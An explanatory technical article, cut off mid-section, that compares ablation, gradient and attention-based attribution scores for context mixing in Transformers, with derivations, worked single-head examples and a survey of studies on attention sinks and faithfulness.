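# Do ablation, gradient and attention scores agree on which context tokens shape a Transformer's representations?

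## What context mixing is and how it is scored

A Transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each of its layers updates these vectors in turn. The design dates from 2017, and nearly all large language models now use it.

Context mixing is the process by which information from other tokens enters a token's vector as it passes through a Transformer layer. Before the first layer, a word's vector depends only on the word and its position. In later layers it also carries information about the rest of the sentence, so the vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. The term comes from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi et al., 2023), which aims to measure how much each word contributes.

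BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018, was trained to fill in hidden words. In one test sentence, "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", it has to choose between "do" and "does". Only "pictures" determines which is correct. The blank is the target token, the other words are context tokens, and "pictures" is the cue word. A good score should show how much each context token contributed to the vector at the blank, or to the choice of "do".

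Researchers score context mixing in three ways. They remove a token and measure what changes (ablation), compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's vector (gradients), or read off the mixing coefficients that the model computes (attention weights). The three methods can rank the tokens in the same sentence quite differently, in large part because of the arithmetic of a single layer.

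### One layer, step by step

Write $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$ as it enters a layer. The layer contains several attention heads, 12 in the standard small version of BERT, which work side by side with separate learned matrices. Head $h$ multiplies every incoming vector by three of these matrices and so makes a query, a key and a value for each token (constant terms left out):

$$q_i^h = x_i W_Q^h, \qquad k_i^h = x_i W_K^h, \qquad v_i^h = x_i W_V^h$$

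The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match. A function called softmax turns these matches into positive weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ij}^h = \frac{\exp\left(q_i^h \cdot k_j^h / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i^h \cdot k_m^h / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of entries in a key. The number $\alpha_{ij}^h$ is the attention weight of target token $i$ on context token $j$; the usual phrase is that $i$ "attends to" $j$. The head then adds up the value vectors in these proportions:

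$$z_i^h = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h v_j^h$$

Another matrix, $W_O^h$, brings each head's result back to full size. The layer sums the heads, adds the token's old vector back in (the residual connection) and normalises the total:

$$u_i = \mathrm{LN}\left(x_i + \sum_h z_i^h W_O^h\right)$$

$\mathrm{LN}$ is layer normalisation: subtract the mean of the vector's entries, divide by their standard deviation, then apply a learned scale and offset. Last comes a small feed-forward network, with its own residual connection and normalisation:

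$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}\left(u_i + \mathrm{FFN}(u_i)\right), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(u) = g(uW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$$

The function $g$ is nonlinear; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer uses the result $\tilde{x}_i$ as its $x_i$.

This is BERT's order of operations. Newer models normalise before the attention and feed-forward steps instead of after them (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Some, such as Llama 2, normalise without subtracting the mean. GPT-type models also restrict the sum over $j$ to the target token and the tokens before it, so later tokens cannot contribute.

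Only the sum over $j$ brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward network, which holds most of a layer's parameters, works on each position separately, but it can still amplify or reduce what attention brought in. Token $j$'s input $x_j$ affects token $i$ in two ways: it supplies the content $v_j$, and its key helps determine how the attention weights are divided among all the tokens. "Remove token $j$" can therefore mean removing its content, its effect on the weights, or both.

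The residual term also needs careful interpretation because, from the second layer up, $x_i$ already contains information from several tokens. Mohebbi and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work that compared the sizes of the residual and attention terms and concluded that BERT does rather little context mixing.

### Scores from ablation

Let $f(x)$ be some output of the model for input $x$, for instance the probability of the right word. The leave-one-out score of token $j$ is

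$$\mathrm{LOO}_j = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus j})$$

where $x_{\setminus j}$ stands for the input without token $j$. The score costs one extra run of the model per token, which adds up on long texts. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, nevertheless take it as the reference for cheaper methods. Their reason is that it depends only on the function the network computes: rewrite the same function with its multiplications in another order and the score stays put, which does not hold for every method.

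The notation $x_{\setminus j}$ is a problem because a Transformer has no natural way to represent a missing token. Deleting the word shifts every later word one position earlier. *Blank-out* keeps the positions fixed by replacing the word with a placeholder, such as the symbol for an unknown word. But the placeholder has its own key and value, so it still receives attention and contributes to the representations.

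*Attention masking*, which You and colleagues use, leaves the token in the input and forbids every token to attend to it. Its term drops out of the softmax, and the other weights grow to fill the gap. In the first layer the new weight on any other token $k$ is exactly

$$\alpha'_{ik} = \frac{\alpha_{ik}}{1 - \alpha_{ij}}$$

In higher layers the vectors themselves have already changed by then, so the weights shift in less predictable ways.

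Mohebbi and colleagues object to taking tokens out of a layer's input at all if the aim is to study mixing. Any change to an input vector changes its query and key, hence the attention pattern, and the experimenter ends up examining a different pattern from the one in question. Their *Value Zeroing* works inside one layer. It sets $v_j^h$ to zero in every head while the new vector for token $i$ is under construction, and leaves all queries, keys and weights alone. Call the resulting output $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$. The score is its cosine distance from the normal output:

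$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}, \tilde{x}_i\right)$$

The score is zero if the target token's output vector still points in the same direction. The attention weight on token $j$ now multiplies a zero vector and is not redistributed to other tokens. Attention masking does redistribute it, and this difference can matter a lot when $\alpha_{ij}$ is large.

### Scores from gradients

The derivative of $f$ with respect to the vector $x_j$, written $\nabla_{x_j} f$, has one entry for each entry of $x_j$. *Gradient saliency* is the length of this derivative:

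$$\mathrm{Sal}_j = \left\| \nabla_{x_j} f \right\|$$

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the token's vector, not how much the token contributed. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an investor whose capital in ten years will be $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums in two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment looks far more important. But if the investor put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first yields 1,050 and the second only 100.

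*Gradient times input* corrects for this by multiplying the slope by the amount:

$$\mathrm{GI}_j = \nabla_{x_j} f \cdot x_j$$

If $f$ were linear in $x_j$, gradient times input would equal the effect of setting the vector to zero. For a nonlinear function it is only a first-order estimate and can be completely wrong. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so saliency and gradient times input are both zero, yet setting $x$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. A model's output is similarly flat when its prediction is confident.

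Their remedy, *Integrated Gradients*, averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ (for text, often vectors of zeros) to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_j} f\left(x' + t(x - x')\right) dt$$

In the toy case, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the path length of 2 gives 1, the correct change. In general, the scores of all tokens add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

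*DeepLift* aims at the same quantity in a single backward pass. It runs the network once on the baseline, and then replaces the slope of each nonlinear function $g$ with the average slope between the baseline's activation $\bar{z}$ and the real one $z$:

$$\frac{g(z) - g(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}}$$

DeepLift applies the ordinary chain rule with these ratios and multiplies the resulting modified gradient by $x_j - x'_j$. In the toy case the ratio is again ½ and the score again 1. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLift approximated Integrated Gradients well in most of their networks but failed in recurrent networks whose gates multiply one signal by another. Attention also multiplies signals, queries by keys and weights by values, so caution seems warranted. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a related family of backward rules, divides the output score among the inputs layer by layer.

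Ancona and colleagues also show how close these methods are to ablation. Setting one input to zero while holding the others at their real values changes the output by exactly that input times the average slope along the way. So gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, and leave-one-out with a zero vector all have the form "input times slope". Gradient times input measures the slope at the real input, Integrated Gradients averages it along a path on which all tokens shrink to zero together, and leave-one-out averages it along a path on which only one token does. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so all three methods give the same scores. Their scores can differ more as the network becomes more nonlinear.

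### Scores from attention

*Raw attention* is the weight $\alpha_{ij}^h$, usually averaged over the heads of a layer, which the model already computes. The equations above don't support the intuitive reading of these weights as shares of information (40% from one token, 5% from another) without further assumptions. Each weight multiplies a value vector, so a large weight on a short vector can add less than a small weight on a long one. The weights also don't reflect the effects of the residual connection or the feed-forward network. And because they are never negative, they can't distinguish a token that made "do" more likely from one that made "does" more likely.

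### Vector or prediction, one layer or all of them

So far $f$ has been an unspecified output of the model. The choice of output makes a large difference, and papers are not always careful about it.

A score may measure a context token's effect on the target token's vector or on the final prediction. BERT converts the vector at the blank into one number, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The logits depend on some directions in the vector more than others. "Martha" might change the vector's direction considerably, by contributing the information that the sentence is about a person, yet leave the choice between "do" and "does" unchanged. Conversely, if the two verbs are nearly tied, a small change in direction can flip the prediction.

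Scoring a prediction also requires choosing between a logit, a probability and a contrast between two candidate words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues warn that the score for a single word combines several reasons why that word might be likely, such as grammar and meaning. A contrast isolates one of these reasons. Mohebbi and colleagues do something similar in their blank-out scores, computing the probability of "do" as if "do" and "does" were the only words available.

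Researchers usually use gradients to explain a model's predictions, but gradients can also be used to explain the vectors inside it. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Hidden Token Attribution, which differentiates a token's vector at a given layer with respect to each input token, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Scores also differ in how much of the network they cover. Raw attention and Value Zeroing describe one layer. But by layer 8, the vector at the position of "of" may well contain much information from "pictures", picked up in layer 3. If the blank then attends to "of", a one-layer score credits "of" and not "pictures". That is correct for layer 8, but it doesn't show which input word mattered. Finding that word requires combining scores across layers. Attention rollout does this by multiplying the attention matrices.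 *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) instead combines scores that cover the whole attention block, including the residual connection and normalisation. Every method of combining layers adds its own assumptions.

A gradient taken at a middle layer is neither a one-layer score nor a whole-model score. The derivative of the prediction with respect to the vectors entering layer 8 passes through layer 8 and every layer above it, and through none below. Put it beside layer 8's attention weights and the two numbers describe different stretches of the network. In their usual forms the scores divide up like this:

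| Score | What changes in the model | What it explains | Stretch of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | One token gives way to a placeholder | Prediction | Whole model |
| Attention masking | No token may attend to one token | Prediction | Whole model |
| Value Zeroing | One token's value vectors become zero | Target token's vector | One layer |
| Saliency, gradient times input | Nothing | Prediction | From the chosen layer to the top |
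| Integrated Gradients, DeepLift | The input, compared with a baseline | Prediction | From the chosen layer to the top |
| Raw attention | Nothing | Proportions in the attention sum | One layer |

### Measuring agreement

When two methods have scored the same tokens, their agreement can be summarized in one number. Pearson correlation measures how nearly the paired scores lie on a straight line. Spearman correlation replaces the scores with their ranks; for $n$ tokens without ties it equals $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a token's two ranks. Kendall correlation is the share of token pairs that the two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. All three correlations range from −1 to 1. Top-$k$ overlap is the fraction of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens that the two methods have in common.

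Another sentence from Mohebbi and colleagues' test set is "Jeffrey has not passed ___ museums." The choice is between "this" and "these", and the cue word is "museums". The scores below are invented.

| Token | Score A | Rank in A | Score B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| museums | 0.60 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| passed | 0.15 | 2 | 0.13 | 3 |
| not | 0.10 | 3 | 0.05 | 6 |
| has | 0.07 | 4 | 0.07 | 5 |
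| Jeffrey | 0.05 | 5 | 0.10 | 4 |
| full stop | 0.03 | 6 | 0.20 | 2 |

Both methods rank "museums" first by a wide margin, so the top-1 overlap is perfect. The squared rank differences sum to 28, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1 − 28/35 = 0.20. Of the 15 pairs, the two methods order 8 the same way and 7 the opposite way, which gives a Kendall correlation of 0.07. The Pearson correlation is 0.90.

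So the same two columns agree almost perfectly by Pearson correlation and hardly at all by rank correlation. The high Pearson figure comes from "museums" alone; without that row, it falls to −0.33. The low rank correlations come mostly from the full stop, together with small differences among words that barely mattered under either score. The two scores therefore agree well enough to find the cue word, but not to rank the rest of the sentence. With only six tokens, random shuffling could also easily produce a rank correlation of 0.20, which is why studies average over many sentences. For instance, You and colleagues compute a Pearson correlation within each example and report the mean.

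Low correlations between attribution methods are also common outside Transformers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median Spearman correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

### Why there is no answer key

Each method's scores cannot be checked against the true contributions, because there is no unique way to divide a joint result into shares. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, attributes the lack of such a check to the fact that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. That is only partly right for a Transformer, since anyone who has the weights can compute every number in the equations above.

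Attribution methods can disagree even when the function is simple and fully known. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages over every order of switching the inputs on, gives each input ½. Leave-one-out gives each input 1, because setting either one to zero brings the output to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the first two methods "somewhat subjective", and Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that every method makes assumptions about what the absence of a feature means and what to compare it with.

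People want a score to reflect what the model computes, a property called *faithfulness*. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person, and warn that confusing the two is dangerous. For example, a method that always highlighted the nearest noun would look sensible to a grammarian on many sentences, even though it doesn't use the model at all.

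Sentences with a known cue word allow a partial check. BERT chooses the right form in 96% of Mohebbi and colleagues' sentences, and it could hardly do so without using the cue, since only that word determines the right form. This is good evidence that the model as a whole uses the cue, but it doesn't show which layer the cue arrives in or by what route, and it doesn't provide a correct ranking for the other words.

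The more usual check is ablation, which removes the tokens that a method ranks highest and tests whether the prediction collapses. This uses one of the three families to evaluate the other two, so leave-one-out wins more or less by definition. Sundararajan and colleagues also gave up on such tests because a drop in the output might come from a fault in the method, a fault in the model, or an input unlike anything in the model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) splits faithfulness into two conditions along these lines. The scores must predict the effects of interventions, and the interventions must be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. The paper argues that gradients fail the first condition and perturbation methods fail the second. The second claim seems too sweeping for BERT, whose training inputs included mask symbols throughout, though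 it seems fair for a vector of zeros.

Ablation tests also disagree with one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines three common ones and proves that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when the selected tokens are removed, sufficiency is the drop when only the selected tokens remain, and infidelity is the squared error when the explanation's scores are used to predict the effect of random perturbations. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree, for example, when a sentence contains two cue words and either alone is enough to produce the output. An explanation that names only one of them gets a perfect mark for sufficiency and the worst possible mark for comprehensiveness.

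Agreement between attribution methods does not show that they are right. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, for example, multiply the same inputs by slopes of the same function, so they will often agree whether or not they are right. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored 116 internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, for their part in judging film reviews positive or negative. These features are directions in the model's vectors, not tokens. With a small neural network as the classifier, three attribution methods agreed with one another at Spearman correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then nudged each feature at the last token and measured how much GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The scores' correlations with the size of that change were only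 0.20 to 0.28, and their correlations with its direction were indistinguishable from zero.

The attribution methods explained the output of the separate classifier that the researchers had trained on the features, while the nudges acted on the language model's own logits. Some of the gap in that result may therefore come from the difference between these outputs rather than from errors in the scores.

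## One attention head worked by hand

The three families can disagree even in a single attention head with three tokens. If we fix one head and one target token and drop their indices, the head's output is $z = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, where the weights $\alpha_j$ come from a softmax over the attention scores $s_j = q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$.

### Zeroing a value and masking a token

Setting $v_j$ to zero removes one term from the sum and leaves the others unchanged, so the normal output minus the altered output is $\alpha_j v_j$.

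Masking token $j$ takes out the same term and also scales up the other weights by $1/(1-\alpha_j)$. The new output is $(z - \alpha_j v_j)/(1-\alpha_j)$, and the change is

$$z - \frac{z - \alpha_j v_j}{1-\alpha_j} = \frac{\alpha_j\,(v_j - z)}{1-\alpha_j}$$

Zeroing compares the token's value vector with the zero vector, whereas masking compares it with $z$, the average the head originally output. Masking also divides by $1-\alpha_j$, which inflates the result for any token with a large weight.

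Suppose tokens A, B and C have attention weights 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and value vectors (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), so $z$ = (0.6, 0.2). Token A, which gets most of the attention but has a zero value vector, is an exaggerated version of the separator symbol in BERT.

| Token | Attention weight | Change from zeroing | Length | Change from masking | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | (0, 0) | 0 | (−2.40, −0.80) | 2.53 |
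| B | 0.15 | (0.60, 0) | 0.60 | (0.60, −0.04) | 0.60 |
| C | 0.05 | (0, 0.20) | 0.20 | (−0.03, 0.20) | 0.20 |

A ranks first by attention score but last under zeroing, where its score is exactly 0. Under masking it ranks first again, with four times the next-highest score, because removing A raises the weights on B and C to 0.75 and 0.25 and increases the output fivefold, to (3, 1).

Both ablations are correct. A contributes no content to $z$, but its presence keeps the head's output small. The 0 is the right score for tracing where the content of $z$ came from, and the 2.53 is the right one for describing how the head would behave without A.

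### Length, direction and the residual vector

The table measures change by length, whereas *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* scores it by cosine distance, which ignores length. Since (3, 1) is (0.6, 0.2) multiplied by five, the two vectors point in the same direction, and masking A also scores 0 by cosine distance.

The two ablations give the same cosine distance for any head on its own, because the masked output is always the value-zeroed output times a positive number. The residual connection makes the distances differ. Suppose the target token's old vector is (1, 1), and ignore normalisation and the feed-forward network. The normal output is then (1.6, 1.2), and masking A changes it to (4, 2), which points in a slightly different direction.

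| Token | Head alone, either ablation | With residual, zeroing | With residual, masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
| B | 0.684 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.051 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Masking has now produced three different rankings of the same three tokens: A, B, C by length; B, C, A by the direction of the head's output; and B, A, C once the residual vector is added. Other heads have a similar effect, because masking rescales each head by its own factor and so changes the proportions in which the heads add up.

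### Two paths in the gradient

A gradient needs a single number to differentiate. Let it be $f = z \cdot w$, where $w$ is a fixed direction, for instance the one that separates "do" from "does". The derivative with respect to a context token's vector has two parts:

$$\nabla_{x_j} f = \underbrace{\alpha_j\, W_V w^\top}_{\text{value path}} \;+\; \underbrace{\alpha_j \big((v_j - z)\cdot w\big)\, \frac{W_K q^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}}_{\text{query-key path}}$$

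The first part is the effect of changing what the token contributes, and the second is the effect of changing how much attention it gets. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, prove this formula for a one-layer text classifier, where the full gradient is the average over the heads. (The target token's own vector also shapes the query, which adds a third part.)

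Suppose the attention weights stay fixed, so a token affects the output only through its value vector. Gradient saliency is then $\alpha_j \|W_V w^\top\|$. The second factor is the same for every token, so saliency ranks the tokens in the same order as raw attention. Token A comes first even though its value vector is zero, because a small change to that vector would reach the output multiplied by A's attention weight, 0.8.

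Gradient times input behaves differently. Without a bias term, $x_j W_V = v_j$, and so

$$x_j \cdot \nabla_{x_j} f = \alpha_j\, v_j \cdot w$$

which is exactly what zeroing the value does to $f$. So with fixed weights, one gradient score reproduces attention and the other reproduces Value Zeroing.

A bias makes the second match slightly inexact. If $v_j = x_j W_V + b$, then Value Zeroing removes both $x_j W_V$ and $b$, while gradient times input leaves $b$ out of the score. Ancona and colleagues avoid this in their proof for linear models by setting the input to zero instead of the value, which keeps the bias in the output and so leaves it out of the ablation score too.

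With the query-key path included, gradient times input becomes

$$x_j \cdot \nabla_{x_j} f = \alpha_j\, v_j \cdot w + s_j\, \alpha_j\, (v_j - z) \cdot w$$

The raw score $s_j$ in the second term is a problem because adding the same constant to every score changes gradient times input but leaves the attention weights unchanged. The table shows this for two sets of scores that both give weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, with $w$ = (1, 1), so that $f$ = 0.8. The columns for the true effect show how $f$ changes when $x_j$ is actually set to zero, which makes both the token's value and its score zero.

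| Token | Scores 2.77, 1.10, 0: true effect | Gradient times input | Scores 0, −1.67, −2.77: true effect | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.40 | −1.77 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.58 | 1.13 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.46 | −0.24 |

In the first case, the estimate gets the order and signs right but doubles the value for B. In the second, it gets two signs wrong. A reader could not detect these errors from the attention weights or the head's output.

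The overshoot for B comes partly from double counting. B's vector affects both the weight and the value, and the gradient adds the two effects as if each occurred with the other factor intact. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, therefore halve the gradient at such multiplications. Halving once here lowers B from 1.13 to 0.56, close to the true 0.58, but also lowers C from a correct 0.20 to 0.10. Edin and colleagues concede that the correction is too coarse when an input affects one factor more than the other.

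The problem is worse in models that normalise before attention. They divide each vector by its own length, so making $x_j$ 1% longer changes neither its key nor its value. Gradient times input measures the slope along $x_j$, which is how the prediction changes as $x_j$ gets longer. In the last layer, a context token can affect the prediction only through its key and value, so its gradient-times-input score is zero however much it contributed. BERT does not have this problem because it normalises after each step.

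One remedy is to treat the length in the denominator as a constant during the backward pass. When Edin and colleagues removed this step from their method, its comprehensiveness score on a yes/no question task fell from 0.69 to 0.36 for Llama-3.2 1B but rose from 0.61 to 0.67 for Qwen-2.5 3B.

### When the softmax saturates

Differentiating with respect to the attention score alone isolates the query-key path:

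$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j\, (v_j - z) \cdot w$$

This is the masking formula without its denominator, so the effect of masking on $f$ is the score's gradient divided by $1-\alpha_j$. For a token with 5% of the attention, the two differ by about 5%, but for a token with nearly all of it, the masking effect is many times larger than the gradient.

If two tokens have scores 10 and 0 and values 1 and 0 (single numbers this time), the first token's weight is 0.99995, and so is the output. The derivative of the output with respect to that token's score is 0.99995 × (1 − 0.99995), or about 0.000045, because the softmax is almost flat at a gap of 10 and a small change in the score barely changes the output. Masking the token, however, moves all the attention to the other one, and the output drops from about 1 to 0. The gradient is about 22,000 times smaller than that drop.

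Saturation shrinks the gradient only along the query-key path. Along the value path, gradient times input still gives the first token $\alpha_1 v_1 \approx 1$, so it can credit a token whose content reaches the output through a saturated head. It will miss whatever made the head attend to that token, such as information in the query.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found this pattern in trained models. They studied two methods. Activation patching replaces one internal activation with the one from a run on a different prompt and measures the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates that change from the gradient. They ranked the components of Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter open model, by true and by estimated effect, and found that the estimate was far too low for many of them, especially keys and queries. Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly and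 uses the gradient only from the attention weights onward, which takes less compute than two extra runs of the model. It gives the right answer in the two-token example because the output is linear in the attention weights.

Averaging the slope as the first token's score rises from 0 to 10 also helps. The average slope times 10 is 0.5, which is the true difference between even attention and full attention. Masking still gives 1 because it is equivalent to setting the score to minus infinity. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) reports the same advantage in hand-built recurrent networks, where Integrated Gradients degraded much less than gradient times input as saturation increased.

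A second-order correction, which adds the curvature to the slope, is less promising for this fault because the curvature of a saturated softmax is tiny too. When the score falls from 10 to 0, the correction predicts a drop of 0.003, but the true drop is 0.5. It may help more with milder errors. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) applies such a correction only to components that a diagnostic flags, and reports that the median error fell by 10.1% in Pythia-410M, 23.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30.1% in Gemma-2-2B.

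*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that freezing the attention weights, which blocks the query-key path, preserved 0.90 of the effect of swapping one complete internal state for another. If that carries over to other models and tasks, scores that ignore this path miss less than the two-token example suggests. The same paper notes that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its pre-softmax score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For the second token above, that change is 10, which is the whole gap between the two tokens' scores.

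Masking can miss a token too. If two tokens have weight 0.5 each and identical values, masking either one moves its weight to the other, and the output stays the same. The gradient with respect to either score is also zero, since $v_j = z$. Zeroing one value, however, halves the output. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and counted, on average, between 65 and 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. These counts also depend on their thresholds for a significant weight and for similar contributions, so the order of magnitude is more useful than the exact numbers.

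### Much attention, short value vectors

Tokens like A are common in trained models. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) first measured this systematically in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They proposed norm-weighted attention, $\|\alpha_j v_j W_O\|$, which is the size of the change in one head's contribution to the layer when $v_j$ is set to zero. Without $W_O$, the three tokens above score 0, 0.60 and 0.20.

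On 992 Wikipedia passages, BERT assigned large attention weights to the separator, the classification symbol, commas and full stops, as earlier studies had found, but the norm-weighted scores of these tokens were generally small. The Spearman correlation between the attention weight and the norm of the transformed value vector was −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the classification symbol, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

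When words were ranked from most to least common, their rank also correlated much more strongly with vector length (0.75) than with attention weight (0.06). BERT thus reduces the influence of common words mostly by giving them short value vectors. With special symbols and punctuation excluded, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, so attention weights also vary somewhat with word frequency.

Researchers now call such tokens attention sinks. The usual explanation starts from the softmax, which forces a head to distribute all of its attention even when it has nothing useful to add. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports this with a small four-layer model that used ReLU attention instead of softmax and developed no sinks. And if a head is to add almost nothing while one token holds most of the weight, that token's value has to be short, as *A Unifying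 View of Attention Sinks* (2026) argues. The triangle inequality gives the bound: with weight $1-\epsilon$ on the sink, other values no longer than $V$ and a head output no longer than $\delta$,

$$\|v_{\text{sink}}\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* why the attention a sink receives has so little to do with its meaning. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary developed extreme activations when placed first in the text. Normalisation then makes these vectors nearly identical, so the first token's key barely depends on the word. In some heads, this key matches almost any query better than the other keys do. In models they trained themselves, a measure of how common sinks are rose from 4.1% to 46.0% as head size increased from 8 to 128.

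Sinks also have short, but nonzero, value vectors in newer models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured five models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. The first token's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times the median length of value vectors in the same head. It also pointed slightly away from the others, with median cosines of −0.1 to −0.2.

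Recent papers disagree about whether such a short vector matters. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that, in most of the vision-language models it examined, sinks among the image tokens received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's length. *Contribution Weights* (2026) set the first token's value to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In heads with small outputs, the output then turned towards the direction of the content words, and the paper concludes that sinks actively suppress information. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink's value as a bias that nearly every token receives.

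These results are compatible. Suppose a sink token gets 90% of the attention and has a value vector of length 0.1, while the other tokens' value vectors have length 1. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.09, and the other tokens together contribute at most 0.10. The head's output is therefore small, and the sink can account for about half of it. Value Zeroing would then show a large change in that head's output but perhaps a negligible one in the layer's output, where the residual vector and the other heads dominate.

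The vision-language paper found sinks in Gemma-4 whose value vectors were of ordinary length rather than short. Removing them changed the output's direction so much that its cosine similarity with the original was between 0.02 and 0.67. The attention pattern was the same as in the other models, so the attention weights alone don't show which kind of sink is present.

### When the scores have to agree

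Gradient times input equals the effect of Value Zeroing if the attention weights are fixed, the values have no bias and the output depends linearly on $z$. The linearity condition rules out an active normalisation step or feed-forward network between the head and the output.

For a single linear output, raw attention is exactly proportional to the effect of Value Zeroing only if $v_j \cdot w$ is the same for every token. Because the attention weights sum to 1, $z \cdot w$ then has that value too, so masking any token leaves the output unchanged and every masking score is zero.

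Agreement in rank is easier to get. Suppose the value vectors all have the same length $L$ and are perpendicular to one another, and measure changes in $z$ by length. Zeroing gives $L\alpha_j$, and masking gives

$$L\,\alpha_j \sqrt{1 + \frac{\sum_{k \ne j} \alpha_k^2}{(1-\alpha_j)^2}}$$

Tokens with larger attention weights get larger attention and ablation scores. Gradient saliency ranks the tokens in the same order when the attention weights are held fixed, so all three families of scores then agree.

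Content words in some models come fairly close to meeting this condition. Mudarisov and colleagues found that, apart from the sink, values within a head have nearly constant length. They also found that the median cosine between these values is about 0.1 in LLaMA and Mistral, though about 0.4 in Gemma. The sink is far from meeting the condition, so leaving it out of a comparison should raise the agreement between the scores, at least within one head.

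Small attention weights also help, because the factor $1/(1-\alpha_j)$ is then close to one. Lopardo and colleagues rely on this when they analyse LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For long texts, a word's LIME score in their classifier is approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_j v_j - \alpha_j^{\circ} v_j^{\circ}\right)\cdot w$$

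where the circles mark the placeholder's weight and value at the same position in a text made up only of placeholders. The leading term $\alpha_j v_j \cdot w$ is the one that gradient times input and Value Zeroing share. But the proof assumes that no word's match with the query is vastly better than another's, so that every weight shrinks as the text grows, and an attention sink violates exactly that.

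## The first comparisons: recurrent classifiers and a six-layer Transformer

The debate about attention as an explanation began with recurrent networks. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied classifiers built on a BiLSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer combines these vectors into a weighted average, $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, and the final layer predicts from that average. Each word therefore has a single attention weight, and many papers of the time highlighted the words with the largest weights as the reason for the prediction.

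### Gradients with the attention held fixed

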